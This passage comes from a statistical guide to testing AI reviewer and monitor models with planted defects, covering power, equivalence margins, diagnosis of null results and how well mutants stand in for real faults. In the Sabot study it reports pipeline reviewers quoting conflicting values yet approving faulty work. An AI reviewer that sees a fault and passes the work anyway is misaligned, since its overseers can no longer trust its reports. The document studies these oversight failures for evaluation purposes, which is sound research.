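Halving the difference to 0.05 raises the required number of pairs to about 940. If 50% of pairs are discordant, detecting the original difference of 0.10 takes about 390 pairs, so researchers should estimate the discordant share in a pilot. The formula is for the approximate McNemar test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p version needs at most three more pairs, while the exact version needs considerably more.

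The accounts study's 100 pairs are far more than its main question requires, since 23 would give 80% power to detect a *J* of 0.40 with half the pairs discordant. They are too few to compare the old and new reviewers, whose difference is 0.14 with 34% of pairs discordant. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 134 pairs, and 100 give only about 68% power.

These figures assume independent pairs. If each company supplies five questions and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the study needs about 420 pairs instead of 233. Miller gives a similar formula that allows for repeated runs. In his example, two models answer 198 questions, and asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6.

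### No errors observed

A reviewer that raises no false alarms on 100 clean twins could still have a true false-alarm rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after zero errors in *n* cases is about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. The limit is about 3% for 100 clean twins and about 15% for the 20 twins of one defect type.

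In Kwon's study, the scoring model judged none of the 178 claims from the shown-list arm to be false. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/178 = 1.7% on the rate of false claims. Kwon attributes 2.1% to the rule, but a two-sided 95% interval gives that figure. Neither limit is safe, because the 178 claims came from only eight files, so Kwon gives the figure for reference only.

### Several defect types

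When a study tests each defect type separately, Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive across those tests to 5%. The researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the first by the number of tests, the second by that number minus one, and so on. If a corrected value is smaller than the one before it, they raise it to match, and they cap all values at 1.

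The second family in the accounts study has six tests. Suppose the exact McNemar test gives these results:

| Test | Only defective flagged | Only clean flagged | *p* | Multiplier | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named defects | 42 | 0 | <0.0001 | 6 | <0.001 |
| Wrong unit | 18 | 0 | <0.0001 | 5 | <0.001 |
| Wrong figure | 11 | 1 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.025 |
| Wrong year | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 3 | 0.117 |
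| Wrong company | 5 | 1 | 0.219 | 2 | 0.438 |
| Missing item | 3 | 2 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |

The result for wrong years is no longer significant, although the estimated *J* for that type is still 0.35. In Kwon's study, Holm's correction across the four comparisons would alone have made both significant results non-significant, because it raises their uncorrected *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.019 to 0.068. After the analysis by file, the smallest *p*-value with Holm's correction is 0.25.

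### Where the guidance on error bars differs

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. When questions share a source, he recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each cluster to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered errors were about three times as large as the ordinary ones. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

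Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that these methods fail with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall grew with fewer questions, and neither clustering the standard errors nor bootstrapping fixed it. They recommend Wilson intervals for a single accuracy and Bayesian intervals for more complicated designs. For clustered questions, their Bayesian model was the only method they tried that worked at every sample size. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution.

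Much of the disagreement is about the size of the study. Miller assumes a large number of questions and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000, while Bowyer and colleagues discuss specialised tests with tens or hundreds. Both advise researchers to allow for clusters and to analyse paired results as pairs. A defect-injection study with 100 pairs is small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' warning to apply. If each version gets one verdict, the Newcombe and Tango intervals already deal with much of the problem. Those intervals require yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't fit averages over repeated runs. For such averages, the accounts researchers could register a permutation test on whole base cases and an interval calculated from the case averages.

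## Reading null and reversed results

The accounts researchers can use the registered rules to assign a verdict to an interval, but not to explain why *J* was near zero or negative. The cause may lie in the study rather than the reviewer.

### No effect found, or no large effect possible

If the 95% interval for *J* runs from −0.10 to 0.14, the study hasn't settled whether the reviewer can tell defective work from clean work, because the data fit both a true *J* of 0 and a true *J* of 0.12. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 would rule out any useful skill. Both results are "not significant", and authors often describe both as "no effect". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles from one social psychology journal, and almost all of the claims rested on a non-significant test.

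No test of a sample can show that *J* is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but researchers can use two one-sided tests to show that it is within some margin of zero. With a margin of 0.05, they first test whether the data contradict the assumption that the true *J* is 0.05 or more, then do the same for the assumption that it is −0.05 or less. If the data contradict both at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that *J* lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

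For example, an estimate of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.015 is 3 standard errors below 0.05 and 3.7 above −0.05. Each test requires 1.645, so the result counts as equivalent to zero. A 90% interval gives the same answer more quickly, because it leaves 5% on each side. If it lies wholly inside the margin, both tests succeed:

| 90% interval for *J* | Different from zero? | Inside ±0.05? | Reading |
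|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.03 | No | Yes | Equivalent: any difference is too small to matter |
| −0.07 to 0.11 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Yes | Yes | Different from zero, but too small to matter |

The second column uses the ordinary two-sided test, which corresponds to a 95% interval. In the last row, that interval is slightly wider, about 0.007 to 0.043, but still excludes zero. In large studies, a difference can be real and still negligible, as it is here, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend reporting both facts in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

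Using a 90% interval keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5% or less, because the true *J* can't be both above the upper margin and below the lower one. The stricter rule registered for the accounts study requires the whole 95% interval to lie inside ±0.15.

That strictness makes equivalence harder to show. If a reviewer with no skill flags a fifth of the clean versions and a fifth of the defective ones at random, a study of 100 pairs will lead to the verdict "practically equivalent" only about half the time, compared with about 69% of the time with a 90% interval. In most of the other cases, the study would be inconclusive.

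To plan for equivalence, researchers can adapt a formula that Lakens gives for averages. If the true difference is zero, Δ is the margin and *p*<sub>d</sub> is the share of discordant pairs, the number of pairs needed is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>)² × *p*<sub>d</sub> / Δ².

The *z* values are 1.645 for the 90% interval and 1.282 for 80% power. The unskilled reviewer gives different verdicts in 32% of pairs, so a margin of 0.15 requires about 122 pairs and a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,100.

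### Where a margin comes from

A margin needs a reason that others can dispute. In studies of back pain, doctors use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because patients begin to report feeling slightly better at that point. Tomek and colleagues give an example based on theory. If a muscle's pH would have to change by about 0.3 for acid to explain a loss of force, a study with a margin of 0.1 can rule out acid as the explanation.

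For a reviewer model, the reason can be practical. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, a reviewer with a *J* of 0.05 flags one more defective output than it would by flagging at random with the same false-alarm rate. With a *J* of 0.15, it flags three more. A firm can compare those extra catches with the cost of running the reviewer.

A researcher who repeats someone else's study can derive the margin from the original. One experiment with 21 people in each group reported that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The team that repeated it set the margin at the effect the original had a one-in-three chance of detecting, which was 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. Their two groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22, and both one-sided tests were significant, so they could reject any effect that the original had a reasonable chance of finding.

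### Diagnosing a null

Before the accounts researchers conclude that a reviewer lacks skill, they should go through six questions in order:

1. Did the defect take effect? If the calculator still received 460, the two versions are the same and there is nothing to detect. The log of what the reviewer received settles this.
2. Could the reviewer have detected it? The reviewer needs access to something that contradicts the defect, and it needs a way to record a flag.
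3. Was performance at the floor or the ceiling? A reviewer that flags 97 of the 100 clean twins can't have a *J* above 0.03. When two reviewers are compared, defects so blatant that both catch them all will also produce a null.
4. Did the scorer pass its positive controls? If it recognises only half of the reviews known to contain a detection and never invents one, it halves *J*.
5. Did the reviewer flag the clean twins for other reasons? Natural weaknesses in the base cases can use up most of the room between the two rates.
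6. Were there enough cases? Only now is it worth asking whether the interval is too wide, and whether more pairs would help.

Following the order saves work and prevents the common mistake of responding to a null by collecting more data. More pairs won't help if the injector isn't working. The answer also changes how to interpret the null. If the reviewer had no access to the accounts, the result is a reason to change the pipeline, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's skill.

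Researchers should run the same checks when they get the result they hoped for. If they look for faults only after disappointing results, they will leave errors in the studies that favored their hypotheses.

### Diagnosing a reversal

If *J* comes out at −0.20, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.09, the easiest explanation to check is a coding error. If the key that links random codes to versions is reversed, a *J* of 0.40 becomes −0.40. If the key is reversed for only a random 60% of the pairs, 0.40 becomes about −0.08, which looks much more like a real finding. Opening ten pairs by hand will usually expose a reversed key, and so will positive controls that went through the same key.

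Unequal exclusions can also reverse a result. Suppose the reviewer would flag 60 of 100 defective versions, but it explains the defects at such length that 55 of those 60 reviews exceed a length limit and return no verdict. If the researchers drop those 55 versions, the flag rate is 5 of 45 (11%) for defective versions and 20 of 100 (20%) for clean twins, so *J* is −0.09. Pooling groups with different mixes of easy and hard defects can reverse a comparison too.

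When a study compares two sets of instructions, the new ones may have changed the results in the clean arm. If they raise the detection rate from 60% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 45%, *J* falls from 0.40 to 0.25 even though the reviewer misses fewer defects. *J* falls because the reviewer objects more often to both defective and clean items, and the increase is larger for the clean ones.

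Chance can also produce a negative estimate. If the true *J* is 0.05 and the reviewer flags a fifth of clean twins, a study of 100 pairs will give a negative estimate about one time in five. An estimate below zero with an interval that includes zero therefore isn't evidence of a reversal. The interval from −0.31 to −0.09 is much harder to explain by chance, unless it comes from one of many comparisons.

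If none of this accounts for the result, the effect may be real, but whether the study can claim it depends on the registered test. Suppose that in 10 discordant pairs, the reviewer flagged only the defective version once and only the clean twin nine times. A one-sided test of the prediction that *J* is above zero gives a *p*-value of 0.999, which means only that the data don't support the prediction. A five-to-five split would also fail to support it. A two-sided test gives 0.021 and could have supported a claim of reversal had it been registered, but switching to it now, or testing the other direction, would mean choosing the test after seeing the data. Researchers who would want to report a reversal should register a two-sided test.

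Testing an explanation of the reversal also requires new data. The accounts researchers might notice that the writer justifies surprising figures at greater length, and guess that the reviewer rewards long justifications. They would have chosen that explanation because it fits the 100 pairs, so they can't test it on the same pairs. They could build new pairs in which both answers have the same length, and register the prediction that the reversal will disappear.

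### The Sabot study

Several of these problems occur together in *Sabot*, a self-published project by one developer, Jott2121. In July 2026, *Sabot* tested whether AI pipelines notice faults planted while they run. A separate agent within the project recomputed the results, but this was not an outside replication. The records of all 2,025 runs are public, along with scripts that rebuild the scores, so readers can check the arithmetic.

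The pipelines were built with three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Each ran in two set-ups, one with added guardrails, and all used the same language model. Jott2121 planted 900 faults and counted a fault as detected only if a component of the pipeline flagged it. The median detection rate across the frameworks was 16.7%. In each set-up, 51% to 61% of the faults went unflagged but the final answer was still correct.

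Jott2121 suspected that the reviewers often noticed faults but didn't report them because they hadn't been instructed to. A second round therefore changed one instruction, requiring the reviewer to report every inconsistency it noticed, quoting the conflicting values, before giving its verdict. Jott2121 published the scoring rules and five predictions before the scored runs, then repeated 825 of the cases. Median detection rose to 55.0% (95% interval 52.3% to 58.0%). The interval reflects only the variation between five repetitions, so it doesn't cover other tasks or later versions of the model.

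Some of the flags counted in the 55.0% detection rate would have appeared without a fault. On clean runs, the reviewers' reports met the scoring rule for a planted fault 1.3% to 32.7% of the time, depending on the fault type, and 17% on average across the six types. A stricter rule that counts only flags quoting text the injection created gives 48% to 53% in five of the six set-ups, so most of the increase remains.

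The increase was in reporting. In one case, a tool returned 74.1 where the source had 47.1. The reviewer quoted both numbers, noted that a third value was correct, and approved the work. By the first round's scoring, which ignores the new reports, half the faults still ended in a correct answer without a flag.

One type of fault, which silently replaced the pipeline's model with a weaker one, produced a null result. Under the new instructions, the reviewers flagged 24.5% of runs with this fault and 26.0% of clean runs, a difference of −1.5 percentage points (95% interval −7.3 to 4.0). Without the clean runs, 24.5% would have looked like a modest success. When Jott2121 matched the sets of runs being compared, the difference was +1.4 points (interval −4.1 to 6.3).

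Neither figure shows that the reviewers cannot detect downgrades, as Jott2121 acknowledges, because the project never declared an equivalence margin. Both intervals would fit inside a margin of 10 points and neither would fit inside 5, so choosing a margin now would mean choosing the verdict. The second question in the diagnosis also applies here, because a weaker model may still do the task correctly and leave the reviewer nothing to object to.

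In one group of cases, detection fell from its ceiling under the new instruction, contrary to a registered prediction. Jott2121's explanation is that a reviewer forced to write a report may commit itself to stating that the fault is absent, and then approve the work. This is plausible, but it came after the result. Detection that starts at its ceiling can also only fall, so some of the drop may be chance. A new experiment could require the reviewer to list the values it read without commenting on them, and test whether detection recovers.

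AutoGen's guardrail set-up uses Magentic-One, in which a lead agent can write a new plan if it decides the work has stalled. The agent did this in 3 of 25 clean runs before the change and 18 of 25 afterwards. The registered scoring rule counted new plans as flags, which gave this set-up a detection rate of 84.7%. Jott2121 recommends quoting 73.6% instead, because all the extra flags were new plans.

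In the first round, the same set-up had produced an apparent reversal, detecting 4.0% of faults compared with 21.0% for AutoGen without the guardrails. This was not evidence that the guardrails did harm, because the set-up had no way of recording a detection in 75 of its 150 cases. On the fault types that both set-ups could flag, the rates were 8.0% and 8.7%. Even the few detections recorded by the set-up with guardrails were new plans of a kind that also occurred in clean runs.

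### A null with a bound

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) decided in advance how precise a null result would have to be. They studied how language models combine reports when some of them share a source. In each of 2,976 artificial cases, two sources made three reports each about a hidden state, and the prompt gave enough information to calculate the exact probability of that state. The error was the squared distance between the model's answer and the exact probability.

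One of their two main tests measured how much the error fell when they grouped the reports by source instead of listing them in order of arrival. They expected grouping to help more when a source's reports merely repeated each other than when the reports were independent. Averaged over four models, the benefit differed by 0.0004 between the two cases, with a 95% interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031.

This null result is informative because of how the study was planned. Shao and colleagues calculated in advance that the difference would be about 0.0184 if grouping made the models respond correctly to repetition. They registered a precision bound of a quarter of that, ±0.0046, and chose the number of cases to make the interval narrow enough. The result lies inside the bound. They report that they did not detect a difference and that the interval excludes differences larger than 0.0031, which claims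 less than "no effect" and is more useful.

However, this bound applies to the average of the four models tested, and layout may matter a good deal for others. Two of the four already gave almost the exact probability in at least 2,974 of the 2,976 cases, so grouping could hardly improve them. At one intermediate level of dependence, grouping made the third model worse and the fourth better. Two models outside the main test showed differences of 0.0345 and −0.0797, and both intervals excluded zero.

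There is also a technical weakness. Models that almost always give the same kind of answer may occasionally do something quite different, and a sample can miss these cases. Shao and colleagues widened the interval to allow for them under four sets of assumptions, and it stayed inside the bound under only one.

### Failed criteria that fixed the framing

For the single-author preprint *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) registered in advance what the paper would be about if its main predictions failed. Sakib trained a small language model to use office software. The model attempted each task eight times, and the training favoured attempts that did better than the rest of their group. This comparison is unfair when a tool happens to fail in only some attempts, so Sakib gave all eight the same random faults, much as a defective case and its clean twin share a base case, and tested whether the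 model then learned faster.

For each kind of random fault, the criterion was an average gain of at least 0.03 in the success rate over the course of training, with a gain in every one of three separate training runs:

| Source of randomness | Gain in each run | Average | 95% interval | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that sometimes fail | 0.054, −0.002, 0.059 | 0.037 | −0.004 to 0.078 | Missed |
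| A grader that wrongly fails 10% of successes | 0.001, 0.020, −0.013 | 0.003 | −0.029 to 0.033 | Missed |

The criterion in the first row was missed because of a single run at −0.002. At the end of training, the method with shared faults was ahead in all three runs, by an average of 5.1 percentage points, and another author might have made that the headline. But both criteria were missed, so under the registration the paper had to be framed as an analysis of when sharing faults reduces noise, not as a faster way to train.

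Sakib calls the second row inconclusive, not evidence of an effect of exactly zero. The interval includes 0.03, the smallest average gain that would have counted as success. Other sources of variation were also large. Repeating one training run on different hardware raised its score from 0.852 to 0.902, far more than the average gain of 0.003.

Registered criteria can also be too easy to pass. On a test of recovering from failed requests, Sakib required an average gain of 5 points and a gain in every run. Sakib reports that the result met this rule, with an average gain of 5.4 points, but also that its interval runs from −1.0 to 12.2. With only three training runs, neither passing nor missing such a rule is strong evidence, and registration was useful mainly because it prevented Sakib from changing the question.

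### Sentences for the results

For the accounts study, with its registered margin of 0.15, each kind of result could have a sentence like these:

| Result | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Supported | "*J* was 0.40 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.51), so the reviewer flagged defective versions more often than their clean twins." |
| Different from zero but small | "*J* was 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13). The reviewer has some skill, but less than the 0.15 that we had registered as the smallest difference that matters." |
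| Equivalent | "*J* was 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12). The interval lies inside our registered margin of ±0.15, so any difference is too small to matter for this use." |
| Inconclusive | "*J* was 0.07 (−0.06 to 0.20). We did not detect a difference, and we cannot rule out one that would matter." |
| Opposite sign, inconclusive | "*J* was −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07). The estimate has the opposite sign to our prediction, but the data fit a difference in either direction." |
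| Reversed | "*J* was −0.18 (−0.30 to −0.06). The reviewer flagged clean work more often, contrary to our hypothesis. The explanation we suggest came after the result and needs a new test." |

Each sentence gives the estimate and interval before the interpretation, so a reader who thinks a margin of 0.15 is too wide can apply a different one to the same numbers.

The most common misstatement is "the groups did not differ (*p* > 0.05)". Tomek and colleagues illustrate it by comparing heart rates in two small groups. The *p*-value was 0.28, but a difference of more than three beats a minute, their margin in the example, was still possible. It would be the same mistake to say that a reviewer "cannot detect" a type of defect because the test for that type wasn't significant.

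Another mistake is to say that an effect "disappeared" when it is no longer significant under a stricter analysis. When Kwon stopped counting repeated runs as separate cases, the evidence for two results weakened and they lost significance, but the estimated differences stayed the same.

Authors also call two rates "equivalent" when they set the margin after seeing the interval, or when they set no margin and the rates merely look similar, such as 24.5% and 26.0%. They say a treatment "backfired" when the estimate is negative but the interval includes zero. In both cases, the accurate word is "inconclusive".

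## From injected defects to natural failures

The accounts study measured its *J* of 0.40 on errors that the researchers invented, but a firm using the pipeline cares about the errors the pipeline makes by itself. The reviewer might catch the same share of both. Even if it doesn't, whichever reviewer does best on planted defects might still do best on natural ones. Most of the evidence from software testing, where researchers have studied this problem longest, concerns this second, weaker claim.

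### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated about 230,000 mutants. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if the test that developers had added to expose the bug also killed a mutant that the older tests had missed. By this measure, 262 (73%) were coupled.

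Some of that coupling may come from added code coverage more than from any resemblance between the mutants and the bug. When the new test ran code that no older test had reached, it killed extra mutants 94% of the time, compared with 59% when it reached no new code. A test that runs new code will probably kill some mutants there whether or not they resemble the bug.

Just and colleagues judged that stronger or additional mutation rules could imitate 32 of the 95 uncoupled bugs. No obvious rule could produce the other 63, and in 37 of those the programmer had used a wrong or overcomplicated algorithm. Single edits to an AI pipeline probably miss similar kinds of failures. For example, changing 460 to 640 imitates a copying error but not a bad plan for answering the question.

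Just and colleagues also found that test suites that kill more mutants tend to detect more real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites kill more mutants and detect more bugs simply because they contain more tests. They drew thousands of random test suites for each of about 300 real bugs. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of the same size.

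Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that this fall exaggerates the weakness of the relationship. A suite either detects a bug or doesn't, so if nearly every suite of a given size detects it, detection hardly varies and can't correlate strongly with mutation score. If mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation can't exceed about 0.8 for a bug that half the suites detect, or 0.58 for one that 90% detect. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most bugs were detected by more than 90% of suites or by fewer than 10%.

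Papadakis and colleagues still found mutants to be a useful guide for improving test suites. Among suites of the same size, they compared the top 10% by mutation score with randomly chosen suites. Where the difference was significant, the high-scoring suites improved bug detection by an average of 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs.

The evidence gives less support for using the mutation score to estimate how many real bugs the tests would catch. Papadakis and colleagues found that half of the real bugs had at least one mutant that behaved almost identically, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) used a different measure and found that about 10% of 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to real bugs. Because the mutation score is an average over all mutants, it mostly reflects faults that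 don't behave like real ones.

Detection rates for injected defects can overestimate or underestimate those for natural failures. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Only one of their programs, with 38 real faults, allowed the comparison. Still, researchers who write ingenious defects for an AI pipeline may underestimate how well its reviewer detects natural failures.

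### The failures that AI pipelines produce

The best-known collection of natural pipeline failures is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, or modes. The table groups these modes by how researchers might plant them, which is a rough judgement and not part of MAST:

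| What planting it takes | Failure modes, with their share of all labelled failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | Action doesn't match reasoning (13.2%), task instructions disobeyed (11.8%), run ends too early (6.2%), conversation history lost (2.8%), conversation restarts (2.2%), information withheld (0.9%) | 37% |
| An error and a check that misses it | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) | 17% |
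| Different behaviour over several steps | Steps repeated (15.7%), finished task not recognised as finished (12.4%), drift away from the task (7.4%), no request for clarification (6.8%), another agent's input ignored (1.9%), role disobeyed (1.5%) | 46% |

An injector can delete a sentence from a message, but it can't easily make an agent drift away from its task, because drift consists of many small decisions, each following from the last. Researchers can imitate some behavioral failures. Zhang and colleagues planted repeated tool calls, and Jia and colleagues told a judging agent to accept work without checking it. But a changed instruction can alter everything the agent does afterwards, so the defective run may differ from its matched clean run in many ways besides the intended fault.

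The usual fault lists include many delays, lost messages and network errors, none of which is a MAST mode, but few verification failures. *LumiMAS* (2025), a preprint on monitoring multi-agent systems, compares its test faults with MAST and acknowledges that they have little to do with verification. A reviewer could do well on such a list without being tested on the most common natural failures.

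MAST's percentages aren't a universal standard either. A language model assigned most of the labels, and on a sample that experts had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or other models from before mid-2025. The mix of failures also depends on the system. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise as MAST defines them when each agent keeps its own private context. Those three modes make up about a fifth of MAST's labels.

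A label also doesn't show that the failure it marks caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a preprint on agents that carry out investigations, applied the MAST labels to newer models. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%.

### When only the defective cases are edited

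The most direct test of whether results from injected errors carry over to natural ones is to give the same detector both. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) come fairly close in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They checked two AI scientist systems, which plan and run experiments and write papers about them, for four methodological pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the pitfall and half without.

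The systems didn't produce enough examples of every pitfall. Where one was rare or absent, as with data leakage and metric misuse, Luo and colleagues planted it by hand in existing projects. To create data leakage, they changed a project's code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the logs to match. A language model then judged each project, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well:

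| Pitfall | Planted by hand? | *J*, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Yes | −0.09 | 83% | 22% | 0.61 |
| Metric misuse | Yes | −0.02 | 76% | 29% | 0.47 |
| Unsuitable benchmarks | Apparently not | 0.15 | 87% | 42% | 0.45 |
| Reporting only the best test results | Apparently not | 0.07 | 67% | 27% | 0.40 |

With the logs and code, *J* was higher for the two planted pitfalls, as expected if planted errors are easier to find. But each value has a margin of about ±0.12, so only data leakage is clearly higher than the rest. The pitfalls also differ in kind, and data leakage may just be easy to see in code. The low scores from the paper alone are also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no sign of the planted leakage.

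Editing only the positive cases also lets a detector score well by noticing the editing, which is the problem sham edits are meant to solve. Suppose a detector can't recognise data leakage. It flags 20% of all projects for unrelated reasons, and it also flags 30% of the edited projects it hasn't already flagged, because the new code doesn't fit the rest. Its detection rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44 and its false-alarm rate is 0.20, so *J* is 0.24, all of it from noticing the edits.

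A better comparison would use natural and planted examples of the same kind of error, each with a clean twin. For a natural failure, the researchers make the twin by correcting the error. The bias reverses because the clean version is now the edited one, so the same unskilled detector would have a *J* of −0.24. For these pairs, the sham edit therefore belongs in the defective version.

### Making the defects more representative

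Software researchers often restore old defects instead of inventing new ones. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They could compile both the buggy and fixed versions for 836 and reproduce the bug for 437. They then separated each fix from unrelated changes, which left 357 usable bugs. Putting a bug back into the corrected program gives a matched pair that differs only in a real programmer's error.

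For the accounts study, the researchers could search the firm's records for wrong answers that someone later corrected. They might lose more than the two thirds of candidates that Just and colleagues lost, because the model version that made the error may no longer be available. The reviewer can still judge the intermediate outputs if the firm saved them. But these records contain only the errors that somebody noticed, which are probably the easier ones.

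The researchers can also weight the planted defects by how often each type occurs naturally. They don't need to give up the balanced design, because they can calculate *J* for each type and then change the weights. Suppose half of the firm's logged failures are missing items:

| Defect type | *J* | Share of planted defects | Share of logged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 0.90 | 20% | 5% |
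| Wrong figure | 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong year | 0.35 | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong company | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
| Missing item | 0.05 | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The reviewer is best at finding the rarest errors, so its *J* falls by almost half. The new interval, about 0.09 to 0.34, is also wider than the original because half the weight now rests on 20 pairs. If the researchers know the natural mix in advance, they can plant more of the common types. Weighting can't account for a type of failure they never planted, such as drift away from the task.

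The weights are also uncertain. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier edition of MAST in which coordination problems between agents made up 37% of failures, compared with 32% in the later edition. It would be sensible to calculate the average with two or three plausible sets of weights.

The remaining remedy is to test the reviewer on a small set of natural failures. If 2% of answers are wrong, someone has to check about 2,000 answers to find 40 failures. Suppose the reviewer flags 18 of the 40. Its detection rate is then 45% (95% interval 31% to 60%), compared with 60% for planted defects. The interval is too wide to prove that natural failures are harder to detect, but it makes a detection rate much higher than 60% unlikely for them.

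The people checking the answers should choose them without looking at the reviewer's flags. If they checked only flagged answers, every failure they found would be one the reviewer had caught, and its measured detection rate would be 100%. Checking all the flagged answers and a small sample of the others wouldn't save much work, because the sample would contain too few failures to estimate how many the reviewer missed. At the accounts study's rates, 1,000 answers would include 792 unflagged ones, 8 of them wrong, so a random sample of 100 unflagged answers would contain about one failure.

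### From a balanced set to everyday use

Even if both rates carry over perfectly, far fewer flags will be right in everyday use than in the study, because defects are rarer. The earlier count of flags in 1,000 outputs was one case of a general formula. Let π be the share of outputs that are defective, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. A share π*D* of all outputs is defective and flagged, while a share (1 − π)*F* is sound and flagged. The probability that a flag is right is the first share divided by the sum of both:

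π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*).

If half of the versions are defective, as in the accounts study, this gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. If 2% are defective, it gives 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196) ≈ 5.8%.

The detector that Luo and colleagues tested would do about as badly. When it had logs and code, its detection rate averaged 78% and its false-alarm rate averaged 30%. About 72% of its flags were correct in the balanced sets, but only about 5% would be correct if 2% of projects had the pitfall.

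If 2% of outputs are defective, the odds that an output is defective are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by *D*/*F*, which is 3 in the accounts study, so there are 3 correct flags for every 49 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, *D*/*F* would have to be 49. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase it only to 5. At the present detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 245 clean twins with no false alarms.

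Of every 1,000 answers, 792 are unflagged and 8 of those are wrong, so an unflagged answer has a 1% chance of error, compared with 2% for all answers. A firm might find that reduction worthwhile if checking the flagged fifth of its answers is cheap.

The firm can also check the study's false-alarm rate without labelling anything. When defects are rare, nearly all flags fall on sound work, so the share of all outputs flagged should be close to the false-alarm rate. The study predicts 20.8%. If the reviewer flags 35% of live outputs and at most 2% of all live outputs are defective, its false-alarm rate must be at least (0.35 − 0.02)/0.98 = 34%, because defective outputs can account for at most 2 of the 35 percentage points. That would mean the clean twins were easier to pass than the pipeline's ordinary work.
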